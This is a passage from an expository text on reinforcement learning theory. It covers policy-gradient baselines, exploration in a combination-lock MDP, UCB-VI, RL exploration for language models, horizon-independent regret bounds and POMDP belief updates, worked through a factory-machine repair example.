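The baseline matters a great deal in practice. Suppose the manager tosses a coin on one worn morning to decide whether to repair, and repairs promptly ever after. From the earlier calculation, the expected return is 64.4 if she repairs today and 62.0 if she runs the machine. Let $\theta$ control the probability of repairing, through the usual logistic curve. At a probability of one half, the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for repairing and −0.5 for running. Ignoring the luck of later days, the updates are in proportion to

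| | After repairing | After running | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | +32.2 | −31.0 | +0.6 |
| Baseline of 63.2 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |

Both versions are right on average. Without a baseline, however, whichever choice the agent makes becomes more probable because all the returns are positive, and the agent needs a huge number of samples to find the small difference between the returns. With the baseline, either choice moves the policy towards repairing.

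The *advantage* of an action, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is how much better it is than the policy's average. *Actor-critic* methods learn the policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic) together, and use the critic to estimate advantages. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) also limits how much each update can change the policy. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, calls PPO one of the most widely used and effective algorithms for controlling robots and virtual characters.

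Policy gradients assign credit rather crudely. An action gets credit for everything that happens afterwards, so a repair on Monday looks better if the factory has a lucky Friday. Only averaging over many runs removes this noise. The method also learns nothing if every run yields the same total reward. Foster and Rakhlin note that existing guarantees for policy gradients require data that already covers the relevant states, which assumes that something else has solved the exploration problem.

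### The combination lock

Undirected exploration can do badly even in a simple MDP, such as a lock with 20 steps and two actions at each step. One action leads to the next step, and the other leads to a dead end that ends the episode. The only reward is 1, for getting all 20 steps right.

An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability $1/2^{20}$, or about once in a million episodes. Epsilon-greedy is no better at first, because until the agent finds the reward, all its estimates are zero and give it no reason to prefer any action. In a bandit, this rule only made regret grow somewhat faster than necessary, but here the expected number of episodes needed to find the reward doubles with every extra step.

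One-step Q-learning still learns slowly after the first success. In that episode the agent updates the first 19 steps before it sees the reward, so only the estimate for the last step changes. The next success changes the estimate for step 19, and so on. An otherwise greedy agent that breaks ties at random needs about two million episodes on average before the correct action has the highest estimate at every step. It could avoid the second million episodes by replaying its first success in reverse order or by planning with an estimated model, since either method carries the reward back to the start in one pass.

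Now suppose the agent remembers where each action led and always heads for the nearest action it hasn't tried. The lock has 40 state-action pairs, and every episode before the first success tries at least one new pair, so the agent needs at most 40 episodes to succeed. It actually needs at most 21, because each of the 20 wrong actions can end only one episode.

The agent needs so few episodes because it sees the intermediate states. If it treated each complete plan as one arm of a bandit, it would have about a million arms, all but one of them worthless. When the agent sees that it has reached step 12, it knows that its first 11 actions were right, even if the episode earns nothing.

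### UCB-VI

Heading for untried actions works in the lock because nothing there is random. In a random environment, one bad outcome may be bad luck. UCB-VI (upper confidence bound value iteration) handles this by combining UCB's margins of error with planning. In the version that Foster and Rakhlin describe, the agent knows the rewards, which total at most 1 per episode, and has to learn only the transition probabilities.

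Before each episode, the agent estimates these probabilities from its counts. It then works backwards from the last step $H$ to the first, starting with $\bar V_{H+1} = 0$, and calculates

$$\bar Q_h(s,a) = \min\Big\{1,\; r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P_h(s' \mid s,a)\,\bar V_{h+1}(s') + b_h(s,a)\Big\}, \qquad \bar V_h(s) = \max_a \bar Q_h(s,a).$$

The bonus depends on $n_h(s,a)$, the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state at step $h$:

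$$b_h(s,a) = 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2SAHK/\delta)}{n_h(s,a)}}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of episodes and $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. At each step of the episode, the agent picks the action with the highest $\bar Q_h$.

The backward calculation lets the agent plan its exploration. Suppose the agent has often reached step 12 of the lock but has never tried one of the actions there. That action gets the maximum value, 1. Step 12 is then worth 1, so the action at step 11 that leads to it is also worth 1, and so on back to the start. The values of the dead ends fall as their bonuses shrink, so the agent takes the path to step 12 from its first action. With a bonus only for uncertainty about the immediate reward, it would have no reason at step 1 to prefer one familiar action to another.

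UCB-VI is more cautious than the lock requires because it allows for chance. With 10,000 episodes and $\delta = 0.1$, the bonus falls below 1 only after 76 tries, so the agent may enter each dead end up to 76 times. This wastes at most 1,520 episodes, which is far more than 20 but far fewer than a million.

The proof follows the same plan as for UCB1. If the optimistic values at step $h+1$ are at least as high as the true ones, and the bonus covers the error in the estimated probabilities, then the optimistic values at step $h$ are also at least as high as the true ones. Working backwards from the last step shows that this holds at every step. The agent's expected loss in an episode is then at most the sum of the bonuses along its path, plus similar margins for errors in the transition estimates. It can lose a lot only by visiting states it knows poorly, and each visit improves its estimates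 for those states. Total regret therefore grows polynomially with the horizon, instead of doubling with each added step.

Foster and Rakhlin also get such a guarantee without optimism, by extending inverse gap weighting, the rule behind SquareCB, to MDPs. For each pair of state and action, the agent uses its estimated model to find a policy that is likely to reach that pair without losing much reward. It then picks among these policies at random, giving lower probabilities to those that seem to lose more. In the lock, the agent chooses among 41 policies, one for each pair plus the current best, instead of a million.

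### Does planned exploration help neural networks?

UCB-VI needs a count for every state, but a robot's camera never takes exactly the same picture twice. Deep reinforcement learning therefore uses substitutes for counts. In *random network distillation* (RND), one network learns to predict the output of a second network that has fixed, random weights. The first network's predictions are accurate for familiar observations and poor for new ones, so the agent gets a bonus reward proportional to the error.

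Early results with such methods were mixed. Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, found that bonuses introduce bias and lead the agent to explore new states slowly when it has little data, and that they can do more harm than good. Foster and Rakhlin, who present the theory in detail, say that it "remains unclear" how much deliberate exploration matters in practice.

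Part of the problem may be how well the networks estimate uncertainty. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) compared several methods in three simulated environments without rewards, measuring how much of each environment the agent visited. An agent that explored only through random variation in its actions visited little of any environment. RND did better in two but failed in the third, a spiral maze. A version of Thompson sampling, which picks one of several trained policies for each episode, did well in the maze but hardly helped in the other two.

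Their own method, DEVOTE, learns reward and uncertainty with separate networks and carries the uncertainty backwards through a Bellman-style update, much as UCB-VI does with its bonuses. It matched or beat the other methods in all three environments. It also earned the most reward in two robot tasks where an easy partial reward can lead the agent to stop short of the real goal. The exploration networks had to be partially reset from time to time because they gradually lost the ability to adapt as the unexplored region moved. The tests used compact descriptions of the state, not camera images, and the method has no theoretical guarantee. Still, the results suggest that planned exploration has worked inconsistently at least partly because of poor uncertainty estimates.

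But finding good behaviour doesn't help if the network doesn't learn from it. In *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Berseth (2025) compared the best 5% of an agent's episodes with its average performance, using DQN and PPO. The best episodes were typically two to three times as good as the learned policy. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards, DQN's average score stayed near zero even though it produced many high-scoring episodes. Adding RND raised returns but widened the gap between the best episodes and the average.

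Some of this gap is expected because the best 5% of episodes include lucky ones and exploration lowers the average. In a simplified version of the game *Breakout*, DQN performed almost as well as in its best episodes once Berseth switched off its random actions. But large gaps also appeared in games with no randomness, where the agent could have repeated its best episode exactly. Berseth concludes that learning from good experience is often the bigger problem. The RND results are also evidence that too little exploration limited these agents, because otherwise the bonus would not have raised their returns.

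### Starting from a pretrained model

A language model that has already learned from large amounts of text doesn't start by choosing at random, which changes its odds of opening the lock. An agent that picks the right action 90% of the time at each step opens the lock in 12% of episodes. At 70% it succeeds about once in 1,250 episodes, and at 50% about once in a million. Ordinary sampling from a good model may therefore provide all the exploration an easy task needs, while a hard task can be as hopeless as it is for an agent choosing at random.

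Researchers have tried most of the classical methods on language models anyway. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists UCB-style bonuses, RND, novelty scores based on a model's internal activity, and bonuses for *entropy*, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability across its choices.

Extra exploration often brings little. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching for documents, with and without a bonus for retrieving a set of passages that no other attempt in the batch had found. With the bonus, the model learned to solve four new problems but could no longer solve three old ones, a smaller net gain than without it. These numbers are tiny, and the original model already tried 40 to 45 different series of searches per problem, so there was little novelty left to encourage. *Distribution-Centric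 Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) found that, for a mathematics model, a moderate level of entropy gave the best average score. A higher level helped on one difficult contest but lowered the average.

Exploration matters more if the aim is to keep a wide range of solutions. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025), ordinary reinforcement learning made a model more likely to succeed within a few attempts. With many attempts, though, the trained model needed an exploration bonus just to match the original model.

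The hardest tasks bring back the problem of the lock. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems it almost never solved. Their algorithm uses the average reward of a batch of attempts as its baseline, so if every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Entropy bonuses made the model's choices more and more random until training broke down, without making more problems solvable. Adding easier problems didn't help either, because the model mostly got better at the easy ones.

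Showing the model the beginning of a correct solution during some of its attempts did help. In the lock, this would be like starting at step 11, where random choice succeeds once in 1,024 episodes. The model applied what it learned to the same problems without the hint, and it solved about 10% more of the hard training problems within 16 attempts. This method requires someone to already have a solution.

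Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, trained a model without needing solutions. The model writes a short plan in words, then chooses actions that follow it. They made the choice of plan more random than usual but kept the actions fairly predictable, and sometimes had the model criticise a failed plan before writing a new one. Random variation in single actions often produced only trivial differences, such as tapping a different part of the same button, whereas a new plan changed a whole series of actions. On a set of coding problems, the original model solved 69% at least once in 2,048 attempts. Their method reached a success rate of 73% per attempt, so the trained model must have learned to solve some problems that the original had failed every time. The best of the other training methods reached 64% per attempt, and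 RND did worse than ordinary training.

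## Does learning over many steps need more data than learning single choices?

A long episode seems harder to learn than a single choice because it has more decisions to get right. The regret bound that Foster and Rakhlin give for UCB-VI grows as $HS\sqrt{AK}$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, so ten times as many steps make the bound ten times larger. But this is only what one proof guarantees for one algorithm. Since 2018, researchers have been working out how much of the dependence on $H$ is unavoidable.

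### A fair comparison

If each step can give a reward of up to 1, an agent can lose up to 100 in an episode of 100 steps, so regret grows with the horizon simply because there is more reward to lose. *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2020) therefore limits the total reward of an episode to 1 and counts data in episodes. When the horizon $H$ is 1, the problem is a contextual bandit with $S$ contexts.

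For that bandit, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of $\sqrt{SAK}$. This follows from the $\sqrt{AT}$ rate for ordinary bandits. If $S$ unrelated contexts come up equally often, each is a separate bandit with $K/S$ rounds, and the regrets add up to $S\sqrt{AK/S} = \sqrt{SAK}$. The dispute is about whether an algorithm can achieve the same rate in an MDP with $S$ states, whatever the value of $H$.

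An MDP learner has one advantage when data is counted in episodes, because it observes 100 transitions in a 100-step episode, while a bandit learner observes one outcome per round. But where every step costs money, as a day of production does, 1,000 long episodes are still far more expensive than 1,000 short ones.

### The conjecture and its refutation

Several algorithms already had bounds with a main term of $\sqrt{SAK}$. In *Open Problem* (2018), Jiang and Agarwal asked whether the assumptions behind such results had hidden the difficulty of long horizons. Many proofs assumed that no single step gives a reward of more than $1/H$, which excludes problems like the lock, where the whole reward comes at once. The bounds also had extra terms that grew with $H$, so they gave no guarantee until there were far more episodes than steps per episode. A robot controller that makes thousands of decisions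 in each run may never get that many runs.

Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that regret must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{SAHK}$. If they were right, an agent would need on the order of $SAH/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, so it would need 100 times as many episodes if each were 100 times as long.

The conjecture lasted two years. As Zhang and colleagues recount, Wang and others refuted it in 2020 with an algorithm whose data needs grow only with the logarithm of $H$. However, it needs about $S^5A^4/\varepsilon^3$ episodes, and its running time is exponential. Zhang and colleagues then presented an efficient algorithm, MVP (Monotonic Value Propagation), with regret of order

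$$\sqrt{SAK} + S^2A,$$

apart from logarithmic factors, which include $\log H$. MVP resembles UCB-VI, but its bonuses are smaller where the possible next states have similar values.

Removing the last logarithm of $H$ took longer. An earlier efficient algorithm managed it with regret of order $\sqrt{S^9A^3K}$, which for 10 states and 4 actions is 40,000 times the bandit rate. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, reduced this to

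$$\sqrt{SAK} + S^8A^3,$$

with no dependence on $H$ at all, even in the logarithms.

### Why the horizon can drop out

The factory machine with a gauge has two states and two actions. A manager who wants to learn its behaviour must estimate four sets of odds, one for each pair of state and action, whether an episode lasts 30 days or 3,000. A longer episode gives her more decisions to get right, but it also gives her more observations of the same four pairs.

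The limit on total reward keeps small errors from adding up over thousands of steps. At each step, chance matters to the extent that the possible next states differ in value. If the agent follows a fixed policy, the variances of the next state's value add up, on average, to no more than the variance of the episode's total reward, which is at most 1/4 for a total between 0 and 1. In a long episode, then, the next state can matter a lot at only a few of the steps. MVP's bonuses depend on this variation, which is why their sum doesn't grow in proportion to $H$.

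The logarithm comes partly from the number of predictions that have to be right at once. The agent uses its estimated odds to predict the optimal value of the next state. This value depends on how many steps are left, so an episode with $H$ steps has $H$ sets of optimal values. A margin of error that covers all $H$ sets has to be wider than a margin for one.

Zhou and colleagues use the fact that, when no reward is negative, extra time never lowers the best achievable total. The optimal value of each state therefore never rises as an episode runs down. If the agent rounds all values down to multiples of 0.01, each state's rounded value can fall at most 100 times. With 10 states, there are at most 1,001 different sets of rounded values, even in an episode of a billion steps.

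The full proof needs more careful rounding, because plain rounding can exaggerate small differences, turning 0.4999 into 0.49 but 0.5001 into 0.50. The algorithm also plans for slightly less than the full episode. If it reaches a state-action pair that it has not yet estimated well, it spends the rest of the episode exploring.

### How many episodes before the guarantee helps?

For large enough $K$, then, learning an MDP takes no more episodes than learning a contextual bandit, up to logarithms. How large $K$ must be depends on the bound. With 10 states and 4 actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the second term of MVP's bound is 400, which $\sqrt{40K}$ overtakes after 4,000 episodes. The second term of the 2026 bound is 6.4 billion, which $\sqrt{40K}$ overtakes after about $10^{18}$ episodes, or about 32 billion years at one episode per second.

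The 2026 bound is also uninformative before about 6.4 billion episodes, because until then it exceeds $K$, the regret of an agent that loses everything. The logarithm it removes is small, since $\ln H$ is only about 21 for a billion steps. MVP's guarantee is therefore more useful for any problem that someone might actually run. The newer result matters because it shows that the leading term doesn't have to depend on $H$ at all.

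Nobody knows whether the second term is necessary. MVP's $S^2A$ is the number of entries in the table of transition probabilities, but an agent may not need to estimate every entry well to act well. Zhou and colleagues suggest trying to prove that a second term larger than $SA$ is unavoidable. Such a proof would show that learning an MDP takes more data at the start than learning single choices, though the difference fades later.

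These bounds still grow with the length of a lock, because $S$ grows with $H$. A lock with 40 steps has about twice as many states as one with 20. The bounds allow extra steps without extra data only if those steps add no new states.

### When the odds change from step to step

All of this assumes that the MDP is *time-homogeneous*, meaning the same transition probabilities apply at every step. Suppose instead that the chance of wear depends on the day of the episode, perhaps because the factory gets hotter during the week. The manager then can't use Monday's data to estimate Thursday's probabilities, so she has to estimate $H$ separate tables, one for each day.

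In this case the conjectured rate is correct. In *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved that a modified MVP has regret of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ when the reward at each step is at most 1. Dividing by $H$, so that the total reward is at most 1, gives $\sqrt{SAHK}$. Treating each combination of state and step as a separate state gives the same formula, because it replaces $S$ with $SH$. With 100 steps, the agent needs about 100 times as many episodes for the same accuracy.

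Up to logarithmic factors, this bound matches the best possible rate for every number of episodes, so the theory is more complete for the harder problem than for the easier one.

### When the agent sees only the total

The comparison also assumes that the agent sees each reward as it comes. A factory might instead report only the profit for the whole run. If the manager still has the gauge readings, she can often work out the daily profits. Suppose ten days with a good machine earned 100, while eight good days and two worn days earned 88. A good day is then worth 10 and a worn day 4. Efroni and others showed in 2021 that learning from totals in this way keeps regret polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps, according to *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2026).

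Without the readings, learning takes far more data. Zhuo and colleagues study an agent that submits a policy for the whole episode and gets back one number. They prove that regret can be as high as $A^{H/2}\sqrt{K}$ for any algorithm, even with only two states at each step. This is the rate for a bandit with $A^H$ arms, one for each sequence of actions. For a lock with 20 steps, the factor $A^{H/2}$ is 1,024. Their algorithm has regret of roughly $(AW)^H\sqrt{K}$, where $W$ is the number of states at each step. The lower bound shows that exponential growth in $H$ is unavoidable, but the exact rate is still open.

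Some problems have structure that limits the regret. For example, if a seller can accept at most $m$ of $H$ offers that arrive one at a time, the number of items left can only go down. The main factor in the regret is then about $(HA)^m$, which is manageable for one or two items. In experiments on this kind of problem, the algorithm performed about as well as UCB-VI, which was given every state and reward.

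A success-or-failure signal can be much less informative than a numerical total reward. Zhuo and colleagues describe work in which the agent sees every state but learns only whether each segment of an episode succeeded. The probability of success rises with the segment's total reward along an S-shaped curve. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so a good segment is almost as likely to succeed as an excellent one, and regret therefore grows exponentially with segment length.

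### Too many states for a table

A rate of $\sqrt{SAK}$ is useless when $S$ is extremely large. In a contextual bandit, SquareCB can handle any number of contexts if one of its candidate models is correct.

In an MDP, an agent may need a lot of data even when the right model is on its list. Imagine a building in which every sequence of 20 left-or-right choices leads to a different room, and one of the roughly one million rooms contains a reward of 1. The agent knows the layout and has one model for each possible location of the reward. The natural logarithm of the number of models is only about 14, but each empty room rules out just one model, so the agent has to search about half a million rooms on average. Unlike in the combination lock, the agent gets no sign along the way of whether its earlier choices were right.

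Foster and Rakhlin show more generally that, for some lists of $S$ models with only two actions, any algorithm has regret of at least order $\sqrt{\min\{S, 2^H\}\,K}$, as long as this does not exceed $K$. Giving the agent a list of value functions instead does not help, since it could compute one from each model.

Learning over many steps can need far more data even when the optimal Q-values are a weighted sum of $d$ known features. LinUCB would learn the weights quickly in a contextual bandit, but in an MDP, regret can be exponential in $d$ or the horizon $H$, whichever is smaller. The agent can't observe an optimal Q-value directly, because its return depends on its later actions, and it doesn't yet know which later actions are optimal.

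### Structures that make learning possible

A stronger assumption is that the transition probabilities themselves are linear:

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i(s,a)\,\mu_i(s').$$

Here the agent knows the features $\phi_i$ but not the $\mu_i$. Suppose a gauge has a million possible readings, but the probabilities of tomorrow's reading are always a blend of two patterns, one for a fresh machine and one for a worn-out one. If the agent knows the proportions of the blend for each reading and action, it only has to learn the two patterns. If the expected rewards are also linear in the same features, researchers call this a *low-rank* or *linear* MDP.

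LSVI-UCB works backwards from the last step, like UCB-VI, but replaces the table with linear regression and uses LinUCB's margin of error. With the total reward scaled to 1, its regret is at most of order $H\sqrt{d^3K}$, ignoring logarithms, regardless of the number of states. *Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* (2026) presents an algorithm whose regret bound has the best possible main term when the probabilities vary by step. On the same reward scale, this term is $d\sqrt{HK}$, so the factor of $\sqrt{H}$ appears here too. If the environment has no randomness, the algorithm's regret eventually almost stops growing.

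Neural networks need a condition that doesn't rely on linear features, such as *Bellman rank*. The optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation everywhere. Other candidate Q-functions may not, and their errors can be arranged in a table for each step, with one row per policy and one column per candidate. Each entry is the candidate's average error in the equation over the states that the policy reaches at that step. The Bellman rank $d$ is the largest rank of these tables, so at each step, every row is a weighted sum of some $d$ rows. A candidate with zero average error on those $d$ policies therefore has zero average error on every policy at that step.

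The BiLinUCB algorithm uses this to eliminate candidates. It picks the candidate that predicts the highest return from the start and runs that candidate's policy. If the prediction is roughly correct, the policy is nearly optimal. Otherwise, the policy must reach states where the candidate violates the Bellman equation, and the agent can reject the candidate. The algorithm needs about $H^4d^2\ln N/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for $N$ candidates. In the building with a million rooms, $d$ is about a million, because each policy ends in a room that gives the agent no information about the others. But if a camera produces countless images of only ten underlying situations, and each image identifies its situation, a variant of the Bellman rank is at most ten.

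Another condition, *coverability*, requires a single distribution over states that gives enough weight to every state any policy is likely to reach. Coverability and Bellman rank each cover some problems that the other misses. No known condition covers every problem that an agent can learn efficiently.

An agent may have enough data to find a good policy but no efficient way to compute it. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, assume that the values of every policy in a given class are linear in known features, and let the agent query a simulator at any state. Finding a policy nearly as good as the best in the class can still be NP-hard, which means no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. An efficient method exists if the values of all possible policies are linear in the features.

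Foster and Rakhlin suspect that the long list of delicate assumptions may be a sign that the problem is too hard. An agent that starts with only a list of candidate models may have too little information.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

Bandits and MDPs of every kind raise the same question: can the agent lose much reward without learning something from it? The *decision-estimation coefficient* turns this into a number. Let $\hat M$ be the agent's current estimate of the environment and $\mathcal M$ the set of models that might be true. Write $J_M(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in model $M$, and $J_M^*$ for the best possible return. The coefficient is

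$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal M, \hat M) = \min_{p}\,\max_{M \in \mathcal M}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim p}\Big[J_M^* - J_M(\pi) - \gamma\, D^2\big(M(\pi), \hat M(\pi)\big)\Big].$$

The agent picks a probability distribution $p$ over policies, and an opponent then picks the true model. The agent's loss is its regret minus a term for the information it gains, which is $\gamma$ times the squared Hellinger distance $D^2$. $D^2$ is 0 if the two models assign the same probabilities to everything the agent would observe and 2 if their predictions never overlap. As in SquareCB, $\gamma$ is an exploration parameter, not a discount factor.

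Suppose the agent in the building estimates that no room has a reward. Its best choice is to pick one of the $N = 2^{20}$ rooms at random, and the opponent can put the reward in any of them. The agent loses $1 - 1/N$ on average and gets an information credit of $2\gamma/N$. With $\gamma$ = 1,000, subtracting the credit from the loss gives a coefficient of about 0.998, because the agent misses almost all of the reward while learning almost nothing. For a bandit with $A$ actions, the coefficient is of order $A/\gamma$, or about 0.002 with two actions.

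An algorithm that solves this minimisation in every episode has regret of at most

$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma \times K + \gamma \times E,$$

where $\mathrm{dec}_\gamma$ is now the coefficient for the worst estimate and $E$ is the total error of the agent's estimates, also measured by $D^2$. A larger $\gamma$ lowers the first term and raises the second. If the coefficient is $C/\gamma$, the best balance gives regret of order $\sqrt{C\,K\,E}$. For MDPs with Bellman rank $d$, $C$ is at most of order $H^2d$. A table of states and actions is the special case $d = SA$.

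The coefficient also limits what any algorithm can achieve. A version of it gives a lower bound of order $\sqrt{HSAK}$ for tabular MDPs whose transition probabilities vary by step, the same rate as before. But the upper and lower bounds don't always match, because the general upper bound depends on how hard the model is to estimate, typically through the logarithm of the number of candidate models, and the lower bound doesn't. This dependence is unavoidable only for some sets of models, and no general theory gives matching bounds for all of them.

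## What if the agent cannot see the state?

Value iteration, Q-learning and UCB-VI all use the current state to choose an action, so the agent has to know which state it is in. Without the wear gauge, the factory manager sees only the parts that come off the machine, so she doesn't know which state the machine is in.

### Adding observations to the MDP

A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) has the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards of an MDP, plus two more components:

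- the set of observations the agent can receive
- the observation probabilities $O(o \mid s', a)$, which give the chance of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$

An agent that cannot see its starting state begins with a belief, which assigns a probability to each state. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, points out that several states may produce the same reading, as when two corridors look alike, and that a noisy sensor may give different readings in the same state.

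In the factory example, the manager's observations are noisy. At the end of each day's run, she tests the last part made, which is defective with probability 0.1 if the machine is then good and 0.5 if it is worn. The other numbers are as before, with $\gamma = 0.9$. We assume she doesn't see the daily profit while the machine is running, because a profit of 10 or 4 would reveal its condition. A repair day produces no part to test, but she knows the machine is good afterwards.

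The agent needs to consider earlier parts as well as the latest one to estimate whether the machine is worn. If the first part after a repair is defective, the machine is worn with probability 0.56. If six good parts came before the defective one, the probability is 0.79, because the machine has had more time to wear out.

### Updating the belief

The manager can calculate these probabilities from her *belief state*, $b(s)$, which is the probability of each hidden state given everything she has done and seen. Each day she updates it in two steps. She first *predicts* how the action has changed the state:

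$$\bar b(s') = \sum_s P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s).$$

She then *corrects* the prediction by Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each state by the chance of the observation in that state and rescaling so that the results add up to 1:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s',a)\,\bar b(s')}{\sum_{x} O(o \mid x,a)\,\bar b(x)}.$$

Suppose the machine is known to be good and runs for a day. The prediction is a 0.2 chance of wear. If the part is defective, the two explanations have weights of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for a worn machine and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for a good one, so the probability of wear is 0.10/0.18 = 0.56. If the part is good, the weights are 0.10 and 0.72, and the probability is 0.12. The next day starts from whichever of these she has reached:

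| Probability of wear in the morning | Predicted after the run | Chance of a defect | After a defect | After a good part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

One defect doesn't settle whether the machine is worn, but two in a row make wear very likely. A good part is only limited evidence against wear, because another day has passed on which the machine may have worn out. If only good parts follow a repair, the probability of wear rises towards 0.31 and levels off.

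An agent can also learn from what it fails to see. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of four squares in a row, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The agent is equally likely to start in any of those three, and its moves succeed 90% of the time. If it moves east twice without seeing the goal, the probability that it is in the fourth, easternmost square rises from 0.33 to 0.74.

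### An MDP over beliefs

The belief can replace the whole history. Suppose two different histories lead to the same belief $b$. Each action then has the same expected reward after both, since this is the average of $R(s,a)$ weighted by $b$. Each action also gives the same chance of each observation, and each observation leads to the same new belief. The same holds at every later step, so remembering more than the belief doesn't help.

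This means that the belief has the Markov property, and a POMDP is an MDP whose states are beliefs. Its Bellman optimality equation is

$$V^*(b) = \max_a\Big[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\,V^*(b^{a,o})\Big],$$

where $b^{a,o}$ is the updated belief after action $a$ and observation $o$. For the machine, the solution is to repair when the probability of wear is above about 0.78. Starting from a good machine, this policy has an expected return of 69.8. With the gauge it was 77.1, so the gauge is worth about 7.3 to the factory.

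The agent needs the whole belief, not just the most probable state. After one defect on the first day, the machine is more likely worn than good, and a manager who assumed it was worn would repair it. But repairing has a value of 57.8, while running the machine for another day has a value of 60.9. There is still a 44% chance that the machine is good, and tomorrow's part will provide more evidence.

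### Straight lines

Even with two hidden states, there are infinitely many beliefs, so value iteration can't store a separate value for each one. Fortunately, the value function has a simple shape.

A plan for a fixed number of days says what to do first and then what to do after each possible observation. Kaelbling and colleagues call such a plan a *policy tree*. It has one expected return if the machine starts good and another if it starts worn. If the probability of wear is $b$, the plan's expected return is the average of the two with weights $1-b$ and $b$, so its graph against $b$ is a straight line.

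With three days left, for example, running the machine every day returns 24.3 if it starts good and 10.8 if it starts worn. Repairing it and then running it for two days returns 11.1 either way. No other plan is better at any belief, so the optimal value is

$$V_3(b) = \max\{\,24.3 - 13.4\,b,\;\; 11.1\,\}.$$

The lines cross at 0.98, so with this little time left the manager should repair only if she is almost sure that the machine is worn. In general, the optimal value is the highest of a finite number of lines, one for each plan worth using. It is therefore *piecewise linear* and *convex* (it can bend upwards but not downwards). With more hidden states, the lines become planes. For an endless run, the value is still convex, but describing it exactly may take infinitely many lines.

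The trouble is the number of plans. With two actions and two possible observations at every step, there are $2^7 = 128$ plans for three steps and $2^{1023}$ for ten. Most of them are worse than some other plan at every belief, so a planner can discard them as it goes, but far too many may remain. (Exact planning for POMDPs is hard in a formal sense as well.)

*Point-based* methods avoid this by planning for a limited set of beliefs, usually ones reached in simulated runs. For each action at a chosen belief, the planner finds the updated belief after each possible observation and looks up which of its stored lines is highest there. It combines these lines into one new line per action and keeps the one that is highest at the chosen belief. The number of lines therefore never exceeds the number of chosen beliefs. Each line also gives a value for every other belief, so the planner doesn't need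 a point for each belief the agent might reach. For the machine, points near 0, 0.12, 0.56 and 0.90 would cover the first two days after a repair.

### What information is worth

Convexity means that free information never lowers the expected return. Suppose that, after the first defect, someone offers to tell the manager the machine's true condition. The machine is good with probability 0.44, which gives a value of 69.8, and worn with probability 0.56, which gives a value of 57.8. Her expected return is therefore 63.1 if she learns the condition and 60.9 if she doesn't, so the information is worth 2.2 to her.

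Spaan explains the shape of the curve by noting that a more certain agent can make better decisions, which is true on average. But he also says that certainty has a value at least as high as a belief in the middle, and this doesn't hold for the machine. Certainty that it is worn has a value of 57.8, while a fifty-fifty belief has a value of about 61.7, because wear lowers the value even though knowing about it helps the agent decide.

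### The QMDP shortcut

Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, used a much cheaper approximation called QMDP. The agent solves the MDP as if the state were visible and then averages the resulting Q-values over its belief:

$$Q_{\text{QMDP}}(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,Q^*(s,a).$$

QMDP would be exactly right if the agent were uncertain about the state today but could see it from tomorrow onwards. Under that assumption, if the machine is worn with probability $b$, running it is worth $77.1(1-b) + 62.0\,b$ and repairing it is worth 64.4, so QMDP repairs when $b$ exceeds about 0.84.

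The optimal threshold of 0.78 is lower because QMDP underestimates the risk of waiting. It assumes that if the manager runs a worn machine today, she will notice the wear tomorrow and repair it. But a worn machine makes a good part half the time, so she may go on running it for several days. The two policies differ most after a long run of good parts. If at least five good parts have followed a repair, the optimal policy repairs the machine after the next defect. QMDP waits for a second defect, because the first never raises the probability of wear above 0.81. Using QMDP lowers the return of 69.8 by only about 0.1.

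QMDP does worse when information costs money. Suppose an engineer will examine the machine after a day's run and report its exact condition for a fee of 1. QMDP never recommends paying, however small the fee, because it assumes that the manager will see the condition the next morning anyway.

The optimal policy uses the engineer, but not every day. After a repair, the manager runs the machine for a day without an inspection. If the part is defective, she orders an inspection after the second day's run. If the part is good, she waits until after the third. She repairs the machine if the engineer finds wear and otherwise starts the same schedule again. This policy raises the expected return from 69.8 to 71.1. Inspecting after every run would lower it to 68.6.

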